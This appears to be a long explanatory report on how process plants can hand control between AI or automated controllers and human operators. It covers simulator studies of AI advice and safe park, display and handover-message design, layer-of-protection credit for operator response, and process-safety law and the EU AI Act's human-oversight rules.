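Even a tool that predicted all five upsets in a trial could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 55%, because a tool with that rate would get five out of five about one time in 20. A convincing trial would count every upset over several months, including those the tool missed, and compare its warnings with those from simple limits and trends. It would also measure whether operators did anything useful with the extra minutes.

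### Displays that show what a controller is compensating for

Two hours after the reactor's jacket begins to foul, the cooling valve is 67% open. That number looks harmless on its own. A **trend**, which plots readings over time, would show the valve opening steadily from 50% while the temperature stays flat. This pattern suggests the controller is compensating for something.

A display can also show the **margin**, or how much room the controller has left to act. For example, it could show that the valve, at its present rate, will be fully open in about four hours. The language model in Alhazmi's experiment received a similar estimate for every safety limit, and a display could give operators these estimates too.

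Neither the trend nor the margin explains why the valve is opening. The reactor might be releasing more heat, or the jacket might be removing heat less well. To tell these apart, a display can show how the measurements depend on one another. The heat that the cooling water carries away is

heat = water flow × 4.2 × rise in water temperature

with heat in kilowatts, flow in kilograms per second and temperature in degrees. Suppose 10 kg of water a second used to warm by 40 degrees, and now 20 kg a second warms by 20 degrees. Both carry away 1,680 kW. The reactor is therefore releasing no more heat than before, but it needs twice as much water, so the fault is probably on the cooling side. Warmer cooling water can have a similar effect, which is why the display should also include the temperature of the water coming in.

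Designers call a display built around such physical relations an **ecological display**. The material balance that nobody calculated at Texas City is an even simpler example. These displays need the right instruments. A false reading can make a balance wrong, although the mismatch can also reveal that the reading is false.

Physical relations may be especially useful with a learned controller. The controller can compensate for a fault by adjusting several valves, so no single trend may stand out. The heat calculation would still show that the jacket was removing less heat for the same flow of water, whichever valves had moved. An operator could use this calculation without understanding how the controller works.

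### Testing takeovers on a simulated formaldehyde plant

The most detailed evidence on AI advice comes from a European project that tested it alongside alarms and procedures. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's simulated plant, which makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 alarms. The 92 volunteers had an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the rest included doctoral candidates and some professors. They watched a five-minute video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training. The researchers list the lack of working control-room operators as a limitation.

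Each person faced three faults, always in the same order:

1. **Pressure control fails on the methanol tank.** Nitrogen normally fills the space left as methanol leaves. The participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand before the pressure gets too low.
2. **The main nitrogen supply fails.** The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and slow the methanol pump in the meantime.
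3. **Cooling fails in the heat recovery section, and alarms flood in.** Only a field operator can repair the fault, so the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18-minute scenario ends.

In all three, conventional control could no longer handle the fault and a person had to step in. The AI only gave advice, so nobody had to take over from it. The faults also began one minute into each run, too soon for anyone to have fallen out of the loop through long monitoring. The experiment therefore tests help during a takeover, but under easier conditions than an operator would face after watching a screen all night.

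The researchers divided participants equally into four groups. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of 87 participants and used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. In the table, the first percentage comes from a Bayesian network, a model of how the measured factors depend on one another, and the second from a logistic regression.

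| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice | Fault 2 | Fault 3 (flood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No | 69% / 79% | 22% / 31% |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No | 87% / 84% | 52% / 38% |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No | 86% / 87% | 36% / 43% |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes | 91% / 89% | 31% / 45% |

Nearly everyone coped with the first fault, so it can't separate the groups.

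During the alarm flood, significantly fewer people failed with coloured alarms than with white ones (p = 0.034), and the group with coloured alarms kept the reactor under control for longer. The researchers call this alarm rationalisation, which they describe as filtering out less important alarms, but both groups received about the same number of alarms in the flood. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the colours, which showed which alarms to deal with first. Removing needless alarms might have helped more.

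Moving the procedures from paper to a screen made no clear difference. Of 31 comparisons between groups 2 and 3, three were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. One of the three was a faster response to the first fault.

### How the AI adviser works

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain how the AI reaches its advice. It first looks for readings that don't fit together, using the measure

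conflict = log[(P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × …) / P(all the readings together)]

where P is a probability. A result above zero means that the readings occur together less often than they would by coincidence. Suppose the nitrogen valve is in automatic 90% of the time and the flow is low 10% of the time, but both are true only 1% of the time. The conflict is log(0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01) = log 9, or about 2.2. The software then tries out possible faults. If assuming a failed control valve brings the conflict below zero, it names that as the fault.

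The software then predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and compares the possible actions by how likely each outcome is and how much it would cost. The researchers put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million, for example. For the first fault, the software recommended switching to manual and setting the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.

A reinforcement-learning agent then narrows this range to one number, in this case 5.6. If the agent's number falls outside the range, the software ignores it and shows the range. This protects the operator from a strange suggestion by the agent, but not from a wrong diagnosis, because the range depends on the diagnosis.

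Finally, the operator sees the fault, its possible consequences and a short procedure. The full procedures remain available on the same screen.

### Faster action, but not clearly more success

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 people who had no AI advice with 25 who did. The performance results cover 21 people in each group. The table shows the average time to the first control action, such as switching the nitrogen valve to manual.

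| Fault | Without AI advice | With AI advice | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | < 0.01 |
| 2: Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | < 0.01 |
| 3: Alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | 0.14 |

These are large gains for the first two faults. In the 2025 analysis, Amazu and colleagues also found that people with AI advice recovered sooner from both faults and set off fewer alarms. For the second fault, their settings were also more accurate and the consequences were less serious. But the share of people who failed did not differ significantly between groups 3 and 4 for any of the three faults.

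In the same analysis, the time to the first action did not help predict who would fail. So the AI's clearest effect was on something that mattered little to success in this experiment, though it could matter more in a process that leaves less time. The number of alarms was the best predictor in the Bayesian network, but this is partly circular, because a person losing control of a plant sets off more alarms.

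In the flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not perform significantly better. Mietkiewicz and colleagues reported an average response time of 680 seconds with AI advice and 788 without it. The 2025 paper defines response time in this scenario as how long the participant kept the reactor under control, so a longer time is better. If the earlier paper used the same definition, the AI group did slightly, but not significantly, worse.

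The AI may have helped so little here for several reasons. The researchers could not model the whole process for this fault, so they built a smaller model just for the scenario. The advice may also have been hard to follow. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the learned agent controlled the reactor's temperature with constant, abrupt adjustments. Software can make these easily, but a person reading them from a suggestion box while alarms sound may not keep up. The flood also always came last, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results.

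The two statistical models give different results for which support was best in the flood. The Bayesian network ranks coloured alarms with paper procedures first, at 52%, while the regression ranks the AI group first, at 45%. The regression's ranking is less convincing because it appears to treat the group as a single number from 1 to 4, which would raise its estimates with each added tool whether or not that tool helped. But the groups were small, and the network's gap between 52% and 31% amounts to only about five people. It is reasonable to conclude that the AI did not solve people's difficulties in the flood, but not that paper procedures work better than AI.

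### Workload and awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues' measurements only weakly support their claim that the AI reduced workload. Participants rated their workload on six scales after each scenario. The overall score did not differ significantly between the groups, and only frustration was clearly lower with AI advice. Heart rate was also lower, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 in one test and 0.09 in another). The comparison included 31 people and did not adjust for their normal heart rates.

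The evidence of lost awareness is somewhat stronger. The researchers asked participants three questions during each scenario, and the AI group scored significantly lower, although the groups did not differ when participants rated their own awareness after each scenario. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the AI group relied too much on the advice, while those who worked through the full procedure learned more about the fault.

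The two groups did not always answer the same questions. According to the 2024 paper by Amazu and colleagues, participants without AI had to say which alarm needed checking first and why, whereas those with AI had to say what the AI's advice was about. A lower score on that question could reflect the change in wording. But the AI group apparently also scored lower on the last question, which asked everyone what would change in the plant after their action, so wording alone can't explain the result.

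Timing might explain part of it. The questions usually came 6, 8 and 12 minutes into the scenario. With the second fault, people with AI advice typically made their main correction within about three minutes, while the others took six, so the AI group may have been answering questions about a problem they had already dealt with. The researchers who scored the answers could also presumably tell who had AI advice, which may have influenced their scoring.

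The later papers don't settle the matter because they appear to draw on the same experiment. Abbas and colleagues report in their summary that awareness rose with AI, but in their results they describe it as lower. Their eye-tracking data show that people with AI looked more at the suggestion box than at the procedure, which fits the idea that they relied on the advice but doesn't show that they understood less.

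Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the AI when time is short and the full procedures when there is time to learn from them, but the AI helped least in the scenario with the most pressure. Their other suggestion, a "what if" display that would show the likely result of following the AI's advice, looks more promising. The software already predicts the next ten minutes, and an operator who sees the prediction can compare it with what the plant then does.

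### What if the advice is wrong?

No group in these experiments received consistently wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's advice as optimal and measured how far people strayed from it. Those who strayed further tended to have worse outcomes, as one would expect when the advice is good. If the advice were bad, the people who followed it most closely could do worst.

The second fault was the closest the experiment came to testing whether people would follow a wrong AI diagnosis. The AI first gave the cause as the control valve, then changed it after about ten seconds to the failed nitrogen supply, which was correct. People with AI took their first control action after 63 seconds on average, so most had probably seen the correct diagnosis by then. The experiment therefore could not show how many would have followed the wrong one.

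How much wrong advice matters depends on how often it occurs and how many people catch it. Let a be the success rate with right advice, b the rate with wrong advice and c the rate with no advice. Advice helps overall only if the share of the time it is right is greater than

(c − b) ÷ (a − b)

For the second fault, the Bayesian network's estimates give a success rate of 91% with correct advice (a = 0.91) and 86% without advice (c = 0.86). If wrong advice cut the success rate to 50%, the AI would have to be right at least 88% of the time to do more good than harm. If operators caught most of the errors and still succeeded 80% of the time when the advice was wrong, 55% would be enough. The success rates for wrong advice are guesses, and the gap between 91% and 86% may be due to chance. But the calculation shows why an operator's ability to spot bad advice can matter as much as the AI's accuracy.

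That ability depends on the operator's awareness of the plant, which the AI may have reduced, and on a source of information that doesn't share the AI's mistake. Suppose the nitrogen flow meter fails and reads low while the real flow is normal. The AI would detect the same conflict between the automatic setting and the low flow, and might attribute it to the valve or the supply. An operator who looked beyond the suggestion box and noticed that the tank pressure was steady would have reason to doubt that diagnosis.

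Researchers could test this on the same simulator by making the flow meter fail in some runs and the valve in others, without telling participants which. They would need to record how many people followed the wrong advice and how long the rest took to reject it. Working operators should take part, because experience may make them better at spotting a bad diagnosis, or at least more willing to overrule it.

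## Can control be handed over in stages?

A plant can often hand over control in stages if the process is slow enough or can wait in a stable state. The best evidence is for **safe park**, an automatic sequence that brings a disturbed unit to a stable holding state without a full shutdown. In a simulator, working ethylene operators with safe park flared less gas before they found a hidden fault than those without it. Evidence for the other methods comes mostly from studies of students, and much of it from simulated vehicles.

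| Method | Trigger | Who has authority | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice with a reason | The controller has little room left to act | The controller, until the operator accepts | The fault is sudden, or false notices have taught operators to ignore them |
| One loop or decision at a time | The operator asks, or one part of the process leaves its normal range | Divided between operator and software | The remaining automation works against the operator |
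| Fallback to a simpler controller | Conditions leave the range in which engineers tested the AI | The simpler controller, with targets from the operator | It depends on the same bad sensor or the same fully open valve |
| Safe park | A defined event, such as a compressor trip, or the operator's command | The automatic sequence, unless the operator stops it | A step fails unnoticed, or the holding state does not stay safe |

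### Notice before the controller runs out

An alert at 80% valve opening would give the operator of the fouled reactor 2.4 hours' notice. The controller would keep running the reactor in the meantime, so the operator could finish another job first. The alert should also include the reason it was triggered. The Air France crew could see that the autopilot had disconnected, but the cockpit displayed no message that their speed readings disagreed.

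The handover procedure also has to specify what happens if nobody answers. The controller can't keep running the process indefinitely as cooling runs out, and it can't hand control to someone who hasn't noticed the request. Starting safe park at a fixed deadline seems the most sensible default.

Driving experiments have tested warnings over much shorter times. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, describes a simulator study by Dijksterhuis and colleagues. Drivers kept closer to the centre of their lane when a system alerted them as they drifted than when a display showed their position. But an alert attracts attention and a display may not, so the study can't show whether the timing of the alert mattered.

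In another simulator, Itoh and Inagaki tested three ways to stop drivers from steering into a passing vehicle: sounding an alert, stiffening the steering wheel, and taking over the steering. Drivers liked the takeover least, but it worked best. This is a reason to let automation act by itself when a person has no time to respond, as a plant's safety system already does.

The drivers in both studies were already steering, so neither study measured how well people take over from automation. Drivers also have much less time to react than the reactor's operator. A car at 110 km/h covers about 300 metres in ten seconds, so a warning has to produce the right reaction almost at once. The operator has up to 17 minutes after the alarm and could have hours after an early notice. With that much time, the operator needs help understanding the fault more than a push to react. They may also accept the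 notice and then forget it, so a plant should repeat it as the margin shrinks.

### One decision at a time

A partial handover can make a distillation column harder to control, even if the operator and the AI each act reasonably. Suppose an AI sets both the reflux and the steam, and the operator takes over only the reflux. The operator increases the reflux to make the product purer, which cools the column, and the AI adds steam to restore the temperature. More liquid then runs down the column and more vapour rises, until the steam valve is fully open or the vapour stops the liquid from draining.

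A plant can reduce this risk by grouping settings that strongly affect one another and handing over each group together. It can also hand over high-level decisions before direct control of the valves. The operator would first choose the production rate while software continued to work out the flows, then choose the setpoints, and move valves by hand only as a last resort. At every stage, the screen has to show whether the operator or the software controls each setting, or partial transfer will create new opportunities for mode errors.

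According to O'Hara and Higgins, Ting and colleagues (2010) tested something similar on a simulated cabin air system. Graduate students supervised variables such as oxygen, temperature and humidity, and the number of variables the software controlled depended on which of five levels it was at. The software changed level when the students' heart and brain signals indicated strain. The students performed better and felt less strain than with a system that responded to errors instead. This suggests that people can work with a process when control of it is transferred in parts, but the experiment did not compare partial transfer with handing over everything at once.

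### Falling back to a simpler controller

When an AI controller stops, advanced control can take over, and if that stops too, regulatory control can. Each step down gives the operator more to decide. The column's operator chooses the targets under advanced control and must also coordinate the setpoints under regulatory control, where the loops still hold pressure, levels and temperature. Bumpless transfer keeps the valves still during each handover.

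The AI controller on the building cooling systems already had a fallback of this kind. It returned control to the ordinary rules when it had no safe action. A plant could also trigger the fallback when a reading falls outside the range that engineers tested or when the AI breaks a constraint. On the fouled reactor, waiting for poor performance would trigger the fallback too late, because the valve would already be fully open.

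If every layer uses the same instrument, one false reading can defeat them all. The fallback also needs upkeep, because after the AI has run for four years, the model inside the advanced controller may no longer match the plant when somebody needs it. Some processes have no layer to fall back to, as with the two valves at Yokkaichi.

A controller near its limit could also switch back and forth. O'Hara and Higgins compare this problem to an alarm that repeatedly sounds and clears as a reading hovers around its limit. One remedy is to set two thresholds. For example, the AI might give up control when the cooling valve passes 90% and become available again only below 75%. Another is to let the software step down automatically but require a person to approve its return.

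### What safe park does

Safe park lets the operator stabilise the process before finding out what is wrong with it. On the reactor, the extra feed produces 250 kW more heat than the cooling can remove. Suppose safe park starts at the 85 °C alarm and takes three minutes to cut the feed, by which time the temperature is 86.8 °C. If the cut removes 400 kW of heat, the reactor starts to lose 150 kW:

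150 kJ/s ÷ 25,000 kJ/K = 0.006 K/s = 0.36 K per minute

The reactor is back at 80 °C about 19 minutes later. The operator may still need 13 minutes to detect the problem, reconstruct what the controller did and diagnose the fault, but the reactor is cooling for most of that time and never comes within 8 degrees of the trip temperature. As in the earlier calculation, material already in the reactor could keep reacting and slow the cooling.

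The software can be simple. In *How To Manage Upsets and Achieve a Stable Condition* (Chemical Processing, 2024), Strobhar recalls an operator who had lost cooling and needed to take the heat out of several towers. The operator had to open five displays in turn, switch a temperature controller to manual on each and set it to zero. Someone interrupted after the second display may forget the other three. A single command could set all five controllers, either as soon as the cooling water fails or after the operator agrees. Strobhar calls the second option "automation by consent".

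ExxonMobil's olefins plant in Beaumont, Texas, built a tool for a similar job. *Furnace Safe Park DCS Tool* (2010) describes how it helps operators take the feed out of several furnaces during a plant-wide upset. The tool summarises each furnace's state and proposes an order for restarting the feed.

Safe park can also create hazards elsewhere in the plant. The trade magazine NPT Procestechnologie warns that a process may pass through several "safe states" before reaching the final one, and that some are less safe than others. When a pump trips, the vessels upstream may start to fill. The warning concerns emergency shutdowns, but a parked unit can affect its neighbours in the same way. A holding state can also become unsafe over time. At First Chemical, a column exploded after being shut down for five weeks.

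Good protection can also lead people to run a plant closer to its limits. Strobhar gives the example of a unit that normally runs at 490 degrees and should shut down at 500. Once an automatic system guards the limit, he says, people may run the unit at 499.

### Eleven operators and a hidden valve fault

The best test of safe park used 11 console operators from a Canadian ethylene plant, whose experience ranged from a few months to 30 years. The operators worked on a detailed simulator of the part of the plant that purifies the ethylene, according to *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021), which the researchers wrote with their industry partners.

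Each run began when the propylene refrigeration compressor tripped. The operator had to close valves and stop pumps to isolate the plant, while excess gas went to the flare. One valve stayed open although the display showed it as closed, and the operator had to discover this while still dealing with the trip.

The response took about 120 moves without safe park, but the operator made about eight with it. The researchers also used state-based suppression to cut the number of alarms from about 250 to about five. The operators worked through the scenarios in random order, with a different faulty valve each time, and rated their workload after each one.

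| Change | Reported workload | Gas flared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding safe park | Lower | Lower |
| Cutting alarms from about 250 to 5 | Lower | About the same |

The researchers measured the gas flared from the first alarm until the operator identified the valve fault. Less flaring could therefore mean that operators found the fault sooner, that safe park isolated the plant faster, or both. The article reports that response time improved, which supports the first explanation, but it gives only one range, 35–70%, for the improvements in response time, workload and flaring. That range can't apply to every combination, because better alarms barely changed the flaring.

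Fewer alarms probably made little difference to flaring because the operators still had to find a valve that looked closed. Removing 245 alarms gave them less to read but didn't tell them anything new about the valve.

The journal abstract of *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022) lists three alarm conditions and six scenarios, whereas the trade article lists two conditions and says that each operator completed four scenarios. The trade article may have left out the middle condition, rationalisation without state-based suppression, for simplicity, but the two accounts imply different amounts of data, 66 runs or 44.

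The abstract also reports that both alarm management and automation significantly affected workload and performance. But the statistical test covered the two outcomes together, so a significant result for alarm management could come mainly from its effect on workload, which would be consistent with the article.

The result for safe park counts against the view that more automation always makes takeover harder. Operators who made only eight moves were apparently better at finding the valve than those who made 120, the opposite of what we would expect if people stay aware of a process mainly by acting on it. Most of the 120 moves were routine steps that took time away from diagnosis. Automating them left the operators with the part of the job that needed thought, which the student experiments often automated.

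But safe park itself did not break down. Wickens and colleagues made the same objection to the nuclear study, and it is fair here too. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, students recovered badly when automation stopped partway through a queue of actions. A run in which safe park stopped after 60 moves would show whether experienced operators also recover badly.

The comparison also favoured safe park in two ways. The plant had used it for about 20 years, so operators lost a familiar tool in the runs without it. They also knew that a valve would fail. In a real upset, an operator who trusted the sequence might not look for a valve that had failed to close.

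### Automating a procedure, with places to stop

Safe park is one kind of **procedure automation**, in which software carries out the steps an operator would otherwise follow on paper. The American standard for continuous plants is the International Society of Automation's ISA-106. ISA (2023) covers procedures including startups, shutdowns, abnormal situations, changes of feed or product, and a "hold step". The society's earlier technical report, *Procedure Automation for Continuous Process Operations* (2013), describes styles ranging from manual to fully automated.

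A plant can choose a style between the two by adding hold points, where the software waits for a person to confirm that it may continue. A restart of the distillation column might work like this:

1. The software fills the bottom of the column to its target level and stops the feed. The operator confirms the level with a second instrument and checks it against the amount of liquid that has gone in.
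2. The software starts the cooling and then the heating. The operator confirms that the pressure is steady.
3. The software restarts the feed and opens the product valves. The operator confirms that as much is leaving as entering.

The software controls each step, then stops at a hold point while the operator decides whether to begin the next. At Texas City, a check at the first hold point could have revealed the overfilling before anyone lit the furnace. But a hold point is useful only where waiting is safe, so the software shouldn't stop between starting the heat and starting the cooling.

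People may also confirm without checking. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008) with a simulated life-support system. Participants followed the automation in about half of the cases where it was wrong, and this rate was about the same for each type of automation, including one that acted only after they approved. A hold point should therefore be safer if it requires the operator to enter a reading from another instrument rather than click "OK", although the experiment did not test this.

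The opposite problem is distrust. Yokogawa, which sells this software, writes in *ISA-106 and Concepts of Procedural Automation* that operators who doubt an automated procedure tend to switch everything to manual. That would bring back the abrupt handoff that the hold points were meant to prevent.

When operators do accept it, procedure automation can remove a lot of work. In *Improving Operations in Continuous Processes Through Procedural Automation*, Yokogawa reports that one refinery cut a switchover from more than 100 adjustments to 10. The job then took a predictable four and a half hours, whoever was on shift. These are a vendor's figures for a planned job, and they don't show how operators coped when the sequence failed.

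### Giving tasks back at intervals

**Adaptive automation** changes how much of the work the machine does during operation. The trigger can be a command from the operator, an event in the process, or a sign that the operator is overloaded or performing badly. One purpose is to give tasks back to operators from time to time so that they stay alert and keep their skills.

O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment that tested whether periodically returning a task to people helps them notice when automation fails. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had non-professionals fly a simulated aircraft while software monitored the engines. Some participants periodically had to monitor the engines themselves, and their monitoring improved by about 66% afterwards. This is encouraging for plants that switch off advanced control for practice, although the participants took back only a monitoring task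 and did not have to recover a disturbed process.

In a study by Ryser (2003), trainee operators ran a simulated methanol process. Those who had practised at several levels of automation understood the automation's role better than those who had trained mainly by hand or mainly with high automation. The level changed only between trials, so the benefit came from varied practice.

Switching can also hurt performance. Di Nocera and colleagues had students play *Tetris* with an aid that showed where each block would land, and turning the aid on or off disrupted their play. In a study with a simulated ground vehicle, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that switching hurt performance when people were already busy.

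That is a serious problem for handoffs, because an automated controller usually reaches its limits during an upset. Most adaptive systems shift work to the machine when the person is overloaded, but a failing controller shifts work to the person. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, call a supervisor's takeover from failing automation the mirror image of adaptive automation. Results from one therefore don't automatically apply to the other.

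It makes more sense to return tasks while the plant is steady and to let operators choose when. Kidwell and colleagues (2012) found that people supervising simulated vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they changed the level of automation themselves than when their performance triggered the change, though their workload was also higher. The intervals would have to be much longer in a plant than in these simulations, because the process responds more slowly.

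### What a handover message could contain

Suppose the reactor's jacket starts to foul at 08:00. At 11:36 the cooling valve reaches 80%, and the operator receives this message:

| Part of the message | Text | Support for including it |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Cooling valve has opened from 50% to 80% since 08:00. Feed rate and water supply temperature have not changed. | Tested with students |
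| What the controller is compensating for | The jacket is removing heat less well. Possible cause: fouling. | Plausible, with mixed evidence |
| Time to the nearest limit | Valve fully open at about 14:00. After that, temperature control may be lost. | Tested indirectly |
| What remains automatic | Temperature control and the 95 °C trip are active. You now control the feed rate. | Plausible, from accidents and mode errors |

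van der Kleij and colleagues tested the first part on a simulated ship that a computer held in position. They had 22 students watch nine readings, such as wind strength and thruster power. In half the scenarios, another task took the students away for about two minutes. An alarm then sounded, and they had to choose one of six responses. In half the scenarios, arrows marked the readings that had changed significantly.

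| Measure | Without arrows | With arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses after an interruption | 58% | 78% |
| Correct responses without an interruption | 80% | 70% |
| Response time after an interruption | 26.4 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

After an interruption, the arrows made students as accurate as those who had been watching throughout. The gain in speed is less certain because it was significant only in a one-tailed test. Even with the arrows, interrupted students took about nine seconds longer than students who had watched without a break or arrows. The researchers suggest that the interrupted students still had to remember what they had been doing. The arrows did not help people who were already watching, and their drop from 80% to 70% may be due to chance. A plant could therefore show the changes only when an operator takes over.

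The students only had to pick a response by applying rules, and they were away for only two minutes, much less than a quiet night shift. The experiment supports telling people what changed, but it can't show how much this would help someone run a reactor.

The closest evidence on showing operators the time left before a limit is reached comes from Adhitya and colleagues' test of a display of predicted alarms, which made students faster but no more accurate. The time must be calculated for the right limit. The reactor's temperature is flat at 11:36, so dividing its remaining margin by its rate of change gives no warning. The message therefore uses how far the valve can still move.

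The evidence for explaining what the controller is compensating for is mixed. O'Hara and Higgins cite evidence that people detect failures better when displays make the automation's behaviour easy to see. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found no such effect, but it drew on few experiments. As for the last part of the message, research shows that operators often don't know when a mode has changed. They therefore need this information, but the research doesn't show that a line of text is enough to make them aware of the change.

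Software should work out the second part from the reactor's heat balance and present fouling only as a possibility, because without a water flow meter, a partly blocked supply line could look the same.

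## What do standards and laws ask of the human overseer?

In process-safety practice, a company can count an operator's response to an alarm as protection, but can usually credit it with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk. The company has to show that the operator has the time, information and practice to respond. The EU's AI Act has similar requirements, but only for high-risk AI, and many AI controllers in chemical plants will probably fall outside that category.

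### What an operator's response is worth

Engineers use **layer-of-protection analysis** (LOPA) to decide whether a process has enough protection. They estimate how often something will start to go wrong, then multiply by the chance that each protective layer fails:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails) × …

Suppose the temperature of the fouled reactor gets out of control once every ten years, and the safety system fails to trip the reactor one time in 100. If the analysis gives the operator no credit, the accident frequency is

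0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years

If it assumes that the operator responds correctly nine times in ten, the frequency is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years

A company with a target of one accident in 10,000 years would meet it only with the credit. Without it, the company would need another layer of protection or a safety system ten times as reliable, so it has a financial reason to rate its operators' reliability generously.

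HSE's *Control systems* gives one failure in ten as typical for an operator in a well-designed system, and one in 100 as the best a company could achieve with exceptional care. If a company claims more than a tenfold cut in risk, HSE treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some practitioners give operators no credit for reducing risk, while others credit them with more than a tenfold cut.

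*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) sets out the usual conditions for crediting an operator's response. The response must not depend on anything that could also have caused the upset or disabled another layer of protection. An operator whose own mistake started the upset gets no credit for correcting it, because the cause of the mistake, such as fatigue, may still be present. The operator needs written instructions, training and enough time, and the company needs evidence that operators succeed at least nine times in ten. HSE adds that the response to a safety alarm should be simple, obvious and always the same.

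A takeover from an AI controller may not meet these conditions. Bridges gives operators no credit for diagnosing a novel fault. If the AI deals with the familiar upsets, the ones it hands over are more likely to be unfamiliar, and analysts can't count on the operator to deal with those.

An operator's response also can't receive the credit if it takes too long. Bridges, a consultant, normally allows 10 minutes for a decision on a complex unit. With 2 minutes to detect the problem and 5 to act, the operator of the fouled reactor would need 17 minutes, but the reactor trips 16.7 minutes after the alarm. If the trip is the deadline, the response would be about 20 seconds too late, even with no extra time to work out what a learned controller has done.

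### When the AI and the alarm share a sensor

Suppose the AI controller and the reactor's alarm use the same temperature sensor. If the sensor sticks at 80 °C while the reactor heats up, the AI does nothing and the alarm stays silent. If false readings cause 30% of the initiating events, the chance that the operator fails to respond is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

The operator's response now cuts the risk by a factor of 2.7 instead of ten, and the accident happens about once in 2,700 years. This assumes the safety system has its own sensor. If it shared one with the other layers, a false reading would defeat every layer, and the accident would happen about once in 33 years.

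LOPA can't account for connections between layers because it multiplies their failure probabilities as if the layers were independent. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) instead recommends fault-tree analysis, which traces how one failure can affect several layers.

HSE is stricter than the calculation. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, explains that the regulator would refuse the credit if the operator relied on the control system's own sensor and alarm display, or if the operator had other demands on their time. Read literally, the second condition would rule out most console operators during an upset. Bridges lets layers share the control system's central hardware, but not its sensors.

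An AI that only gives information can also become part of a protective layer. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) keeps its AI separate from the safety function so that faults in the AI do not affect safety. This design is sensible, but it stops protecting people once a company counts the operator's response to the AI's predictions as a safeguard, because a wrong prediction can then disable a protective layer.

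### When the operator seldom acts

Bridges estimates how practice affects an operator's reliability. He starts from a failure rate of 0.0008 for a task someone does several times a day, then raises it for poor conditions and lack of practice. His example multiplies it by 2 for slight fatigue and by 3 for having no standard for spoken communication, both of which he considers normal in the industry. Leaving out a term that matters only for very frequent tasks, the formula is

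P(failure) = 0.0008 × 6 × (250 / n)^0.6

where n is how many times a year the operator practises the response, counting both drills and real alarms.

| Practice | Chance of failure | Tenfold credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | Just under 0.1 | Yes |
| Once a year | 0.13 | No |
| Once every three years | 0.25 | No |

This is one consultant's formula, so the exact figures deserve little trust. But if practice matters at all, operators can lose their credit when a good AI controller prevents the alarms that gave them practice. The company would then have to replace that practice with drills. Bridges suggests that one drill a year for each alarm may be enough. This seems to contradict his formula, but he argues that operators also learn from drills on similar alarms.

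Drilling every operator on every alarm that counts as a safeguard takes time. In Bridges' example, a unit with 20 operators and 130 such alarms needs 2,600 drills a year, or about 22 hours per operator. He says a random sample of 131 drills could be enough to show that operators are reliable. That may be enough to measure their skill, but each operator would get much less practice, with only six or seven drills a year.

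Bridges also reports drills at three sites, where staff handed operators a card naming an alarm and timed their response. Every operator succeeded in time, but because the card named the alarm, the drills did not test whether operators would notice it. Bridges recommends doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, which has no effect here because the observed rate was zero.

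Chambers acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether operators stay as reliable as the original analysis assumed. This problem is likely to grow with AI, because a company may do the analysis while its operators still remember running the unit by hand and still rely on that analysis years later.

### What process-safety law requires

The US process safety management standard applies to sites with more than a set amount of certain hazardous chemicals. Companies must train operators before they start the job, retrain them at least every three years, and record that they understood the training. If this training were an operator's only practice, the chance of failure would be about one in four by Bridges' formula, so meeting the legal minimum does not justify a tenfold credit.

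The standard also covers changes to technology, equipment and procedures. Before making a change, a company must consider its effect on safety. It must also inform and train the affected staff before they start up the changed process. Replacing operators' manual control with an AI would almost certainly count as a change.

The standard is less clear on whether retraining an AI already in use counts as a change, because it exempts replacements that meet the same design specification. A retrained controller could have the same inputs, outputs and limits but move the valves differently during an upset. It would be safer to treat retraining as a change and let operators practise with the new version.

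The EU's Seveso III Directive (2012) applies to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Their safety management systems must cover training, alarm management and changes to the plant. The directive sets no interval for refresher training and leaves most of the detail to companies and national authorities. Neither the directive nor the American standard mentions AI.

### When the AI Act requires human oversight

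Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override the system or stop it in a safe state. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automation. Under Article 26, the company that uses the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

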